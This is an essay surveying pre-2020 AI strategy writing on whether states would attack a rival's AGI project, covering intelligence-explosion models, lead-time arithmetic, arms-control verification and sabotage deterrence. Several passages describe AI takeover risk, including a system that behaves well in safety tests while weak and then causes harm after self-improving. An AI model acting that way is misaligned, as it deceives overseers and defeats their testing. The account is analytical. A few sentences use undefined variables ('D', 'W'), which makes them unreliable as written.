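# Preventive war against a rival's AGI project in AI strategy writing before 2020

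## The question and the writers who raised it

The question of preventive war in AI strategy is whether states would attack a rival's artificial general intelligence (AGI) project when it was close to success. AGI is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, including AI research. Some writers expect such systems to design better successors, and expect the state that owns them to gain overwhelming military power within a few years or even months.

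Before 2020, few people asked about preventive war against a rival's AGI project outside a small circle of philosophers, an economist and the staff of a nonprofit in California. Scholars of international relations have since taken up the question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that states have gone to war before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power, and they ask whether states would do so over AI. They doubt it, but make a large exception for the case in which everyone can see that the rival's AI is already improving itself rapidly.

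### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion." In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought this would more likely than not begin before 2000, and he welcomed it. His article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, though he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

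Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the same idea under the name "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he supposed that the human era might end within a month or two of the event, or even a day or two. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Vinge was thinking of laws and customs, but a government that feared another's machine and expected no law to stop it could still use force.

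The philosopher David Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, split the argument into premises that critics could attack one by one. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished AI of at least ordinary human level, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+"), and AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse ("AI++", or superintelligence). He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will soon follow AI, and that AI++ will soon follow AI+. He concluded that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but it assumes that intelligence is a single thing comparable across systems. Chalmers granted this assumption for the sake of the argument and admitted it was open to question.

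Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, to be conservative, though he thought that years would not be an unreasonable guess. The difference matters a great deal for the question of war. A shift in power that takes decades resembles the ordinary rise of a large economy, and rivals have time to copy it, bargain over it or get used to it.

Chalmers also described a "speed explosion", a mechanism logically separate from Good's idea that could make the time short. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, counted in the designers' own time, and that AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite, although physical limits would end the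 process earlier. A rival that waited for two doublings as proof would have only one year left. This toy calculation shows why writers who believe in an intelligence explosion worry that states will have to decide before they have the evidence.

In Chalmers's account, "unless something prevents it" covers disinclination, disasters (such as a nuclear war), and active prevention, where people decide that superintelligence would be bad and stop the research that leads to it. An attack on an AGI project would be active prevention by military means. Chalmers did not estimate how likely any of the three were, and he thought that considerations internal to AI could not rule them out.

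Whether an intelligence explosion will happen remains in dispute. Rendall and his co-authors think the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of one. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. That objection is fairly strong in the case of weapons.

Writers have used different terms for the AI that would start an intelligence explosion. Good wrote of ultraintelligence. In a 2011 abstract for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong described programs able to substitute for people in almost every field, "including AI research". Patell and Guest (2026) use "powerful AI" in *Demonstrating Restraint*. The ability to do AI research matters most here, because an AI that could do every office job except AI research might make its owner very rich but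 would not by itself start an intelligence explosion.

### Preventive war and preemptive strike

Strategists distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks. *Striking First* (2006), a study that Karl Mueller and four co-authors at the American research organisation RAND wrote for the US Air Force, sets out the difference. A preemptive attacker believes the enemy is about to attack. The study's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attacker faces a less immediate threat but expects the military balance to move against it and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive on this definition.

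An attack on an unfinished AGI project would nearly always be preventive, since the project's owner cannot yet use what its rivals fear. Writers and governments do not always keep to that term. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, write of "preemptive military intervention" to hinder an American superintelligence project, which RAND would call preventive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not imminent. The choice of word matters legally because international law accepts a truly preemptive strike as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

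Mueller and his colleagues argue that the decision to strike first depends on two things, how certain the attacker is that the enemy will otherwise attack and how much better off the attacker would be for striking first. In a preventive war, the advantage of striking first depends on how the two sides' strengths would change before the enemy chose to attack. Political drawbacks can outweigh a military advantage, as they did in October 1973, when Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt.

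If an intelligence explosion would give the owner of an AGI project irresistible power, a rival's gain from acting early is about as large as a gain can be, because there may be no later war to fight. But the certainty of the threat is very low, since nobody has seen an intelligence explosion and a state that owned the results might leave its neighbours alone. Much of the disagreement among later writers is about whether a frightened government would focus more on the potential gain or on the uncertainty.

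### Three attacks under one name

Discussions of war over AGI run together three attacks that differ in who strikes, when and why.

In a disarming strike, the owner of a successful AGI project uses the result to destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate, including their nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong had this attack in mind when they wrote that a large technological gap might allow the leading power "to safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals". The underlying idea is what the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Writers usually compare it to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, use the term "trampling" for the general danger that the leader will use its advantage to undermine another country's survival. They doubt that such an advantage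 is possible, because the leader would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and against a nuclear power that would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

In a preventive attack, the state that is behind strikes before its rival's project succeeds. It fears that the leader will otherwise launch a disarming strike or have it at its mercy. Rendall and his co-authors ask about this kind of attack and give practical reasons for doubt. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and strikes on data centres would mean war between China and the United States, both nuclear powers, over research that looks harmless. On the other side, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some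 risk of nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power.

A preventive attack need not be a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe escalating measures that states could use to block a rival's monopoly on advanced AI. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with model weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run. The next is open cyberattacks on power plants and data centre cooling, and the last is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Someone who calls preventive action likely may therefore agree completely with someone who calls preventive war unlikely. Writers do partly disagree, though. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of the published estimates of preventive conflict, and a group led by Zachary Burdette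 of RAND at the low extreme.

Patell and Guest also show that a government must believe three things before fear of a rival's project becomes a reason for war: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the rival is on course to get one, and that the rival would want to use it to trample others. Doubt about any of these lowers the incentive to attack. So does the belief that the advantage would be temporary, because a state that expects to catch up only has to hold out until then.

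In the remaining case, a state attacks on safety grounds, because it thinks the project could escape control and kill everyone, including its owners. A state with this fear would have as much reason to stop an ally's or a private company's project as an enemy's. Strictly, such an attack falls outside RAND's definition of a preventive attack, which presupposes that the enemy might otherwise attack, because the state is trying to prevent an accident.

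One government can have both motives, and writers easily merge them. Shulman and Armstrong wrote in a single sentence that developing AI capable of an intelligence explosion puts all states at risk from accidental catastrophe or from the military dominance of one power. They were explaining why states should want a treaty, and both dangers support that case. Combining them works less well in a forecast of war, because different measures address each one. Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals with credible commitments not to trample them. If that worked, it would remove the motive to attack for a government that fears domination, but not for one that fears an accident. Proof that the AI was perfectly obedient would calm the government that fears an accident but might well alarm the one that fears the AI's owner. After an attack, a state that had acted to protect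 the balance of power could return to its own AGI project right away, whereas one that sincerely feared extinction would have to give up its project or explain why it was safer.

Evidence for one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence for the others, so the first thing to settle about each work below is which attack its author has in mind.

### The main texts, 2005 to 2019

Chalmers remarked in 2010 that most discussion of the subject had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute. This nonprofit, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said it aimed to work out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good. Its nearest academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at the University of Oxford. Much of the early writing came from these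 two institutes.

- 2005: Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist, *The Singularity Is Near*
- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*
- 2009: Carl Shulman, Singularity Institute, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*
- 2010: David Chalmers, Australian National University, *The Singularity*
- 2011: Carl Shulman, Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong, InhibOx, abstract on an AI arms race for *Singularity Hypotheses*
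- 2012: James Miller, Smith College, *Singularity Rising*
- 2013: Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, *Racing to the Precipice*
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute, *Superintelligence*
- 2017: Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*
- 2018: Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, University of Cambridge, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*
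- 2018: Allan Dafoe, Future of Humanity Institute, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*

Shulman and Bostrom each wrote or co-wrote three of these. Almost none of the writers were scholars of war. The exception was Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the causes of war. As late as 2026, Rendall and his co-authors wrote that their colleagues in international relations had looked overwhelmingly at "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task.

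## Shulman and Armstrong on arms control and intelligence explosions

Carl Shulman's 2009 paper addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of machines as capable as skilled humans. Several authors had called for such regulation to allow more time to make the machines safe. Believers in the Singularity replied that it would fail because countries compete with one another, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman discussed how "sapient software programs" differ from nuclear weapons. He worried in particular that an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for people to deliberate at length about it or supervise it.

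Two years later, Shulman returned to the comparison in an extended abstract, written with Stuart Armstrong, that outlines a longer paper. They argued that a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from the race for the bomb in three ways. A small lead in research could produce an enormous military gap, the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and states would find a treaty harder to verify and enforce. They concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would have more trouble coordinating.

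### How months become generations

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect automated weapons to upset the balance of power. Drones had taken on a much larger role by 2011, but a state with slightly worse drones can still fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried instead about the pace of research. In their scenario, a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project gives one state advanced AI systems that nobody else will have for some months, or perhaps years, and the state uses them to set off an intelligence explosion. Rivals only a few months behind may then be many technological generations behind, until they have intelligence explosions of their own. Leads of that length were plausible, since years had separated the first tests of the early nuclear powers.

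Some invented numbers make the step easier to follow. Suppose that a new generation of military technology normally takes ten years of research and that the leader is six months ahead. That is a twentieth of a generation, and it would hardly matter in a war. Now suppose that the leader's AI systems do research a hundred times as fast as people did. In six months they do fifty years' worth, which is five generations. If L is the lead on the calendar, g the time a generation takes at the ordinary pace and s the speed-up, then by the time the rival's own intelligence explosion begins the gap in generations is

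s × L ÷ g

Nobody knows s, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a speed-up of ten, the same six months give half a generation, an edge that older weapons can offset. Shulman and Armstrong also planned to examine the balance between a project's internal growth and the diffusion or exchange of technology. If spies or scientific contacts pass on the leader's discoveries after a delay shorter than L, that delay replaces L in the formula. A project that leaked as badly as the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union might never get far ahead. But at a hundredfold speed-up, even a rival who stole everything one month late would be about eight years behind. The formula counts only research, and the leader would still have to turn its designs into working weapons while the gap lasted.

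Shulman and Armstrong argued that a lead of many technological generations is much more likely to let a state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals than any one generation is to give a decisive advantage over the one before it. This makes sense because a safe disarming strike has to destroy or intercept nearly every warhead. Even a handful that get through can destroy cities. A better way of finding submarines would help, but it would do nothing about missiles on trucks, and the other side would have time to adapt. A state five generations ahead might solve all of these problems at once. Shulman and Armstrong's argument doesn't require naming the weapon that would do this, so it is hard to check or refute.

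Specialists have not settled the matter since. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by experts on AI and national security, considers whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spreads these capabilities, the leader gets no monopoly for its rivals to fear, and attacking the leading project would solve very little.

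### Accident risk and the interest in restraint

AI might be dangerous during development, whereas a nuclear bomb is dangerous mainly when used. The Manhattan Project offers a faint parallel, because its scientists considered whether a test might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller confirmed the result in 1946, after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong thought the episode a poor guide to whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe.

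Shulman and Armstrong based their expectation of danger from AI on a 2007 argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Whatever a system's goals are, it can usually achieve them more easily with more resources and better protection against attack. A system might therefore behave well during safety tests, while it is weak, and cause great harm after it has improved itself. Shulman and Armstrong thought developers could very probably avoid this if they had plenty of time and worked carefully under central direction, since they could then abandon any approach that looked risky. A race takes away that time, and each state has reason to accept more risk than all of them together would want, because a disaster would fall on all of humanity while the gains from being first would go to one state.

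Shulman and Armstrong illustrate the trade-off with extra computing power, which lets a state run AI systems at superhuman speed or in very large numbers. Progress accelerates, but people can no longer supervise the systems in detail, and systems that decide so quickly need very general decision methods, which makes them harder to predict and constrain. The states most likely to take the lead are those that underestimate the danger or care less about it, an effect they meant to study in a mathematical model. Rivals who feared an accident would therefore have some grounds to distrust the leader's assurances, because the lead would be weak evidence of carelessness. Shulman and Armstrong do not draw this inference, though it bears on whether a rival might attack on safety grounds.

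The fear of accidents also gives states a reason to agree to a treaty. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable and the nuclear powers protect their allies, so states can live with one more nuclear power. But an AI disaster would harm the winner of the race too, so even a state that expects to win could gain from slowing the race down. Arms control depends on a common interest of this kind. *When the world's at stake*, a 2026 War on the Rocks article on verifying AI agreements, cautions that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where states have none.

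It is less certain that governments would feel that interest. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, he asked whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes this exchange as a reason to worry that publicity about the danger might start the race sooner. The group was considering prevention at home and assumed that the United States could do nothing about the foreign project, so a government that thought it could stop both projects would face a different choice.

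### Verification and enforcement

Shulman and Armstrong saw more promise in an agreement to continue research under stricter safety measures, with all the powers sharing the benefits, than in a ban. They argued that small advances in AI bring economic and humanitarian gains that far outweigh their near-term drawbacks, and that superhuman AI promises still greater gains in health, wealth and the handling of problems such as climate change. Governments would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks before giving all this up. Sharing the benefits would also ease the fear of domination, at least for a government that trusted the others to keep their word.

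Even a modest agreement has to define what it restricts. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey of proposals, reports an argument by Goertzel and Pitt that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed. Goertzel and Pitt expected that speculative long-term risks would not lead governments to regulate a technology with such a vague definition and such obvious economic benefits. A government deciding when a rival's research had become a reason for war would find the line just as hard to draw.

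An AI arms control agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear one. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which other states can look for. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI development needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout the territory of every participating state.

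Others at the time were more pessimistic about arms control. Tomasik quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that a global agreement on AI-driven weaponry would face the same insurmountable obstacles as nuclear disarmament and that international institutions could not verify it. Tomasik also cites a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found no case in which an arms control agreement had held back a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. Greenwood later acknowledged that the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles was arguably more significant, but it stopped one use of a known technology and did not restrict technological development. However, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union believed that its missiles might escape human control, so Greenwood's cases are weak evidence about a technology that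 might threaten its own maker.

Shulman and Armstrong's most original point concerns punishment. When a state breaks a nuclear agreement, the others can punish it afterwards, but a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might by then be strong enough to withstand the sanctions. The threat of punishment can deter only if the other parties can detect a violation and respond before the violator becomes strong enough to ignore them. A rapid intelligence explosion shortens the time they have, perhaps to months, while the lack of visible inputs makes detection slower. Ordinary arms control can tolerate slow inspections and diplomatic disputes because the violator is still vulnerable when they end, but an AI treaty might not be able to tolerate such delays.

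### Surveillance by early AI

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Shulman suggested that governments could use narrow AI and early forms of AGI to analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping, making it easier to ensure that nobody was developing more advanced designs. Shulman's proposal would shorten D. Tomasik drew on the 2009 paper to make a similar point, that private developers would find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improved.

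Elsewhere Shulman proposed using AI systems as treaty inspectors. Such a system could have unlimited access to a country's secrets if its builders restricted it to reporting treaty violations. This would avoid a problem raised in the *War on the Rocks* article, that human inspectors may learn far more than they came for. Better detection usually exposes more secrets, which can make a treaty harder for a government to accept. But the AI inspector would have to be incorruptible, and both sides would have to believe that it was. A government that could establish this would already have solved a good part of the safety problem that the treaty was meant to address.

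Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the public would accept surveillance on this scale because of AGI risk alone, although they noted that surveillance was growing for other reasons. Tools good enough to find a hidden AGI project may also require AI close to AGI, so they might not exist until late in the race, and the states leading it would have them first.

Shulman and Armstrong came close to accepting this in 2011. They wrote that if early AI systems caused no catastrophe but gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety regulations, which would provide "a chance to 'go slow' on subsequent steps". Enforcement by the winner of a race might protect the world from later, more dangerous systems, but it would not make the race itself less dangerous, and the losers would have to hope that the winner's interest in safety was sincere.

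### The case for acting early

If punishment after the fact may fail, a state that wants to stop a violator has to act before the intelligence explosion is complete. It might have to act on suspicion, because AI research leaves few visible traces and W might expire before the evidence was conclusive. Even without a treaty, a government that expects its rival to be able to disarm it next year has its best chance of resisting this year.

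In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong also wrote that even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could eventually rebuild civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed billions probably would not. They also thought a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences, such as permanent totalitarianism, if the country used it to entrench itself. Someone who accepted these claims and thought either outcome likely enough could conclude that a rival's project was worth stopping even at a serious risk of nuclear war. They would still need to estimate the probabilities, which the abstract does not do, and have some reason to think that an attack would do more than delay the project.

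In the 2011 abstract, states that do not trust their rivals with complete power either speed up their own AI research and ensure that the government controls any system capable of an intelligence explosion, or negotiate. The abstract does not mention a state attacking a rival's project before it succeeds, whether from fear of domination or of an accident. Shulman's abstract for the 2009 paper is about regulation and the nuclear comparison. Tomasik cites that paper for its ideas on surveillance and arms control, as do Sotala and Yampolskiy.

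Where the 2011 abstract involves force, the leader is the one that could use it, mainly in a disarming strike that a gap of many generations might make safe. Shulman and Armstrong also wrote that a leader could secure its monopoly with a much smaller loss of resources and lives than the United States would have had to accept to keep its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949. The comparison implies that the state already ahead would stop others from catching up. The leader would also be the one using early AI to enforce safety rules. This resembles an attack on safety grounds, since the purpose would be to prevent an accident, but the enforcer would already have a decisive advantage and so would have little to fear from retaliation.

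Tomasik's essay comes a little closer to describing force against an unfinished project. He thought governments would eventually take over AI research, and that at some point the US military would confiscate a private project from Google or Facebook if the military was not already secretly ahead of them. Developers might escape by moving to a "safe haven" country, but he supposed that the international community might prevent this, much as it tries to suppress terrorism abroad. He had in mind a small country sheltering a private company, so we can infer little from this about an attack on a great power. In discussing nanotechnology, he imagined a leader with an "incentive to attack everyone else before the tables turned", which is preventive reasoning, again by the state that is ahead.

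One possible reason for the omission is how Shulman and Armstrong picture an AGI project. If AI research needs only clever people and computers, there is no obvious target to attack. Secrecy would make early action both necessary and very difficult. If everyone could see the projects, a state could attack one more easily, but inspectors could also find a violator sooner, and sanctions might arrive in time. Much of the argument therefore depends on how easily a state can hide an AGI project.

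### Whether a project can be hidden

Around 2010 the common view was that AGI could be developed in secret. McGinnis and the economist James Miller, who wrote *Singularity Rising*, both thought that developers could build AGI unnoticed far more easily than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, noting that cutting-edge high-tech research tends to need major investments, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect.

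Their doubt seems better founded now, because developers of the most capable AI systems rely on very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states had verified three types of nuclear agreement, how well the methods had worked and the politics surrounding them. He then applied the lessons to AI development that uses thousands of such chips. He found that, with the right preparations, the difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level that states had managed in the nuclear case. Of the two inputs that Shulman and Armstrong listed, the hardware has become easier to detect, but the researchers and their ideas have not. Baker's comparison would be much weaker if somebody found a way to reach AGI with a modest number of ordinary computers.

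In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that large data centres are exposed to sabotage, and that this exposure can itself keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, a state would not make an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Like Shulman and Armstrong, they think a lead in AI might be decisive. But in Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 abstract, a state can cheat without its rivals noticing in time, while in the 2025 strategy it expects them to notice and act. If rivals can detect the project early enough to stop it, the threat of sabotage might deter a state from trying.

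The deterrence theory's weak point is what rivals can see. A satellite can find a data centre, but the same building may serve ordinary customers one month and run AI research the next. The objection of Rendall and his co-authors, that the research looks harmless, is strongest here. The *War on the Rocks* article asks whether inspections would detect anything soon enough to be useful, and a saboteur faces the same question. Acting too early means attacking a commercial computing centre on a guess, while acting too late means attacking a state that may be able to disarm its attacker. Some contributors to the volume from Perry World House and RAND see this ambiguous period before AGI arrives as the most dangerous. The theory therefore needs much more than visible buildings. Rivals must also be able to see each other's progress, which depends partly on ideas that satellites cannot detect.

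### A treaty that allows attack

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has since come to favour a far stricter agreement than the one Shulman and Armstrong discussed in 2011, under which AI research would have continued. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the institute's technical governance team, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the design because the parties do not trust one another.

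According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories to the draft treaty need not enforce the ban on countries outside it, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to that end. States may use sanctions and asset restrictions against a country that develops superintelligence. Article XII acknowledges their right to carry out narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against the facilities concerned if other methods are ineffective. Such an attack would be made on safety grounds, since the treaty's purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction. The country under attack would have to take the attackers' word for that, and it might well suspect the United States and China of protecting their own position.

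To deal with a violator that could withstand later sanctions, Article XII lets states intervene before the project is finished. This requires them to find the facility, which is more reasonable to assume for projects that need huge numbers of chips than for the small hidden teams people imagined in 2010. The article also makes force a last resort, as most people would want. But sanctions take time to work, and governments take time to agree that they have failed. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, states that followed the sequence could use up W before they reached the last step, and a state that feared this would be tempted to skip the earlier ones.

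## Bostrom on decisive strategic advantage and conflict

Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a lead of some months might let one state safely disarm the others. Bostrom spent a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on that possibility, asking whether the leading project would get that far ahead, how many people would control it, and whether they would use their position to take over the world. In two short passages he also considered the possibility that a state might attack a foreign project before it succeeded, which the 2011 abstract does not mention.

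### The advantage and the singleton

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient to enable an AI project "to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78). The definition concerns what a project could do, so a government might hold the advantage and never use it. The advantage also does not have to last. Under Patell and Guest's stricter definition, the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The difference matters for war because a holder whose lead will soon run out has a reason to use it while it can. Bostrom writes of turning a temporary advantage into a permanent singleton.

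A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. It could be a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. These all count as singletons because they could solve the world's major coordination problems. A treaty among the great powers might therefore create one without anyone being defeated. A government losing the AGI race would care a good deal about which kind would emerge, and would have to guess in advance.

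### How takeoff speed and lead decide the matter

Bostrom calls the transition from human-level to greatly superhuman machine intelligence "takeoff". If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome.

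To estimate how long a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The second superpower to develop each one trailed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Leads of a few months to a few years are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom thought that mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel to AI, since they need no new physical infrastructure. For example, British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics found them in 1976 and 1978.

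Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up very unequal. In Bostrom's example, one project has a six-month lead and each takeoff lasts a year. A system takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover point, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to disable the competing projects.

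He gets the acceleration from a simple relation. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose that a constant outside effort *c* doubles a system's intelligence *I* every eighteen months, because improvement gets easier as the system gets better. Once the system's own effort counts as well, growth follows

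d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

After the crossover, the point where the system's effort equals the outside effort, the system's capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and notes that physical limits would end the process.

Under Bostrom's equation, a watching rival would see unmistakable evidence only late, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. A year after the crossover the system is not quite four times as capable as it was at the start, and after fifteen months about eight times. Nearly all of the thousandfold gain comes in the last three months. A rival on the same curve but six months behind would have gained less than fourfold when the leader reached a thousandfold gain. All this depends on improvement continuing to get easier. If recalcitrance stayed constant and the system supplied all the effort, the equation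 would give exponential growth, and the leader would stay ahead by the same ratio.

Imitation narrows a lead, and Bostrom compares it to a headwind that slows the front cyclist and shelters those behind. But a laggard may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, just as a cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI system running its own project would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, observed in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during that period. If she is right, a very large gap could open only late.

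### Whether the holder would use it

Bostrom compares a decisive strategic advantage to the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, when the United States proposed international control in the Baruch Plan and did not conquer the world. He then lists reasons why people in such a position might hold back.

People and states are usually cautious with what they already have. A state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion, even though the bet would break even on average. Leaders may also settle for a good enough result, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, even when they succeed in taking power, and this kind of uncertainty makes people hesitate before an irreversible step with no precedent.

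A divided organisation also risks repeated seizures of power by ever smaller factions. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and exclude the other forty. Nothing then prevents thirty-five of the sixty from excluding the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five from doing the same again. Anyone in the original hundred might therefore sensibly prefer to keep the existing rules.

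The last restraint is the harm that conquest would do, which Bostrom thinks technology could largely remove. Conquering the world with the bombs of the 1940s would have been almost unthinkably destructive. A state that could disarm every other state at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, would be much more tempted to strike first, and so might a state whose propaganda could persuade other populations to disarm voluntarily. If the leader meant to benefit everybody, for example through a fair world government, Bostrom doubts there would even be a cogent moral objection. He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than past experience suggests. An AI that held the advantage itself might have none of the inhibitions that restrain humans.

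A rival government could conclude from this that a larger lead is easier and safer to use, so the leader's caution and fear of losses would protect the rival least when it most needed protection. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has since drawn a distinction that the button example blurs. He says a state has a decisive strategic advantage when it is practically certain to achieve its aims against any adversary, and an "overwhelming" one when it can also do so with negligible losses to itself. An American government with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone because some Chinese warheads could still reach American cities, or because it would lose the gains from trade.

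### What Bostrom says about attack

Bostrom first discusses attack on page 84, where he considers how governments might respond once they realise what an AI project might lead to. He expects them to nationalise projects on their own territory. A powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or military conquest. A state that failed to acquire the project "might instead destroy it, especially if the host country lacks an effective deterrent". The condition about deterrence suggests that a project in a small country would be in more danger than one in a nuclear power, though Bostrom does not develop the point.

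A government can attack only a project it has noticed and taken seriously, and Bostrom was doubtful about both. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. Like Shulman and Armstrong, he thought AI research was hard to monitor because an ordinary software company could serve as a front. Officials might also avoid the subject because it had become associated with hype or with some discredited figure. He could not rule out a total intelligence failure, in which case there would be no preventive war.

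In chapter 14 (p. 249), Bostrom imagines two nations racing to build the first superintelligence, with one visibly pulling ahead. If the winner will take everything, the side that is behind "might be tempted to launch a desperate strike against its rival". The leader, anticipating this, might be tempted to strike preemptively. A clash between powerful states could be bloody. Bostrom adds that a "surgical strike" on the rival's AI project might trigger a larger confrontation, and might not be feasible if the host country had taken precautions.

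Bostrom discusses a strike on a rival's project in five sentences and two endnotes, in a chapter of 27 pages. He gives no estimate of how likely such a strike is. In RAND's terms, a strike by the laggard would be preventive, while one by the leader could be preemptive, because a leader that would otherwise have left its rival alone might attack for fear that the rival was about to attack first.

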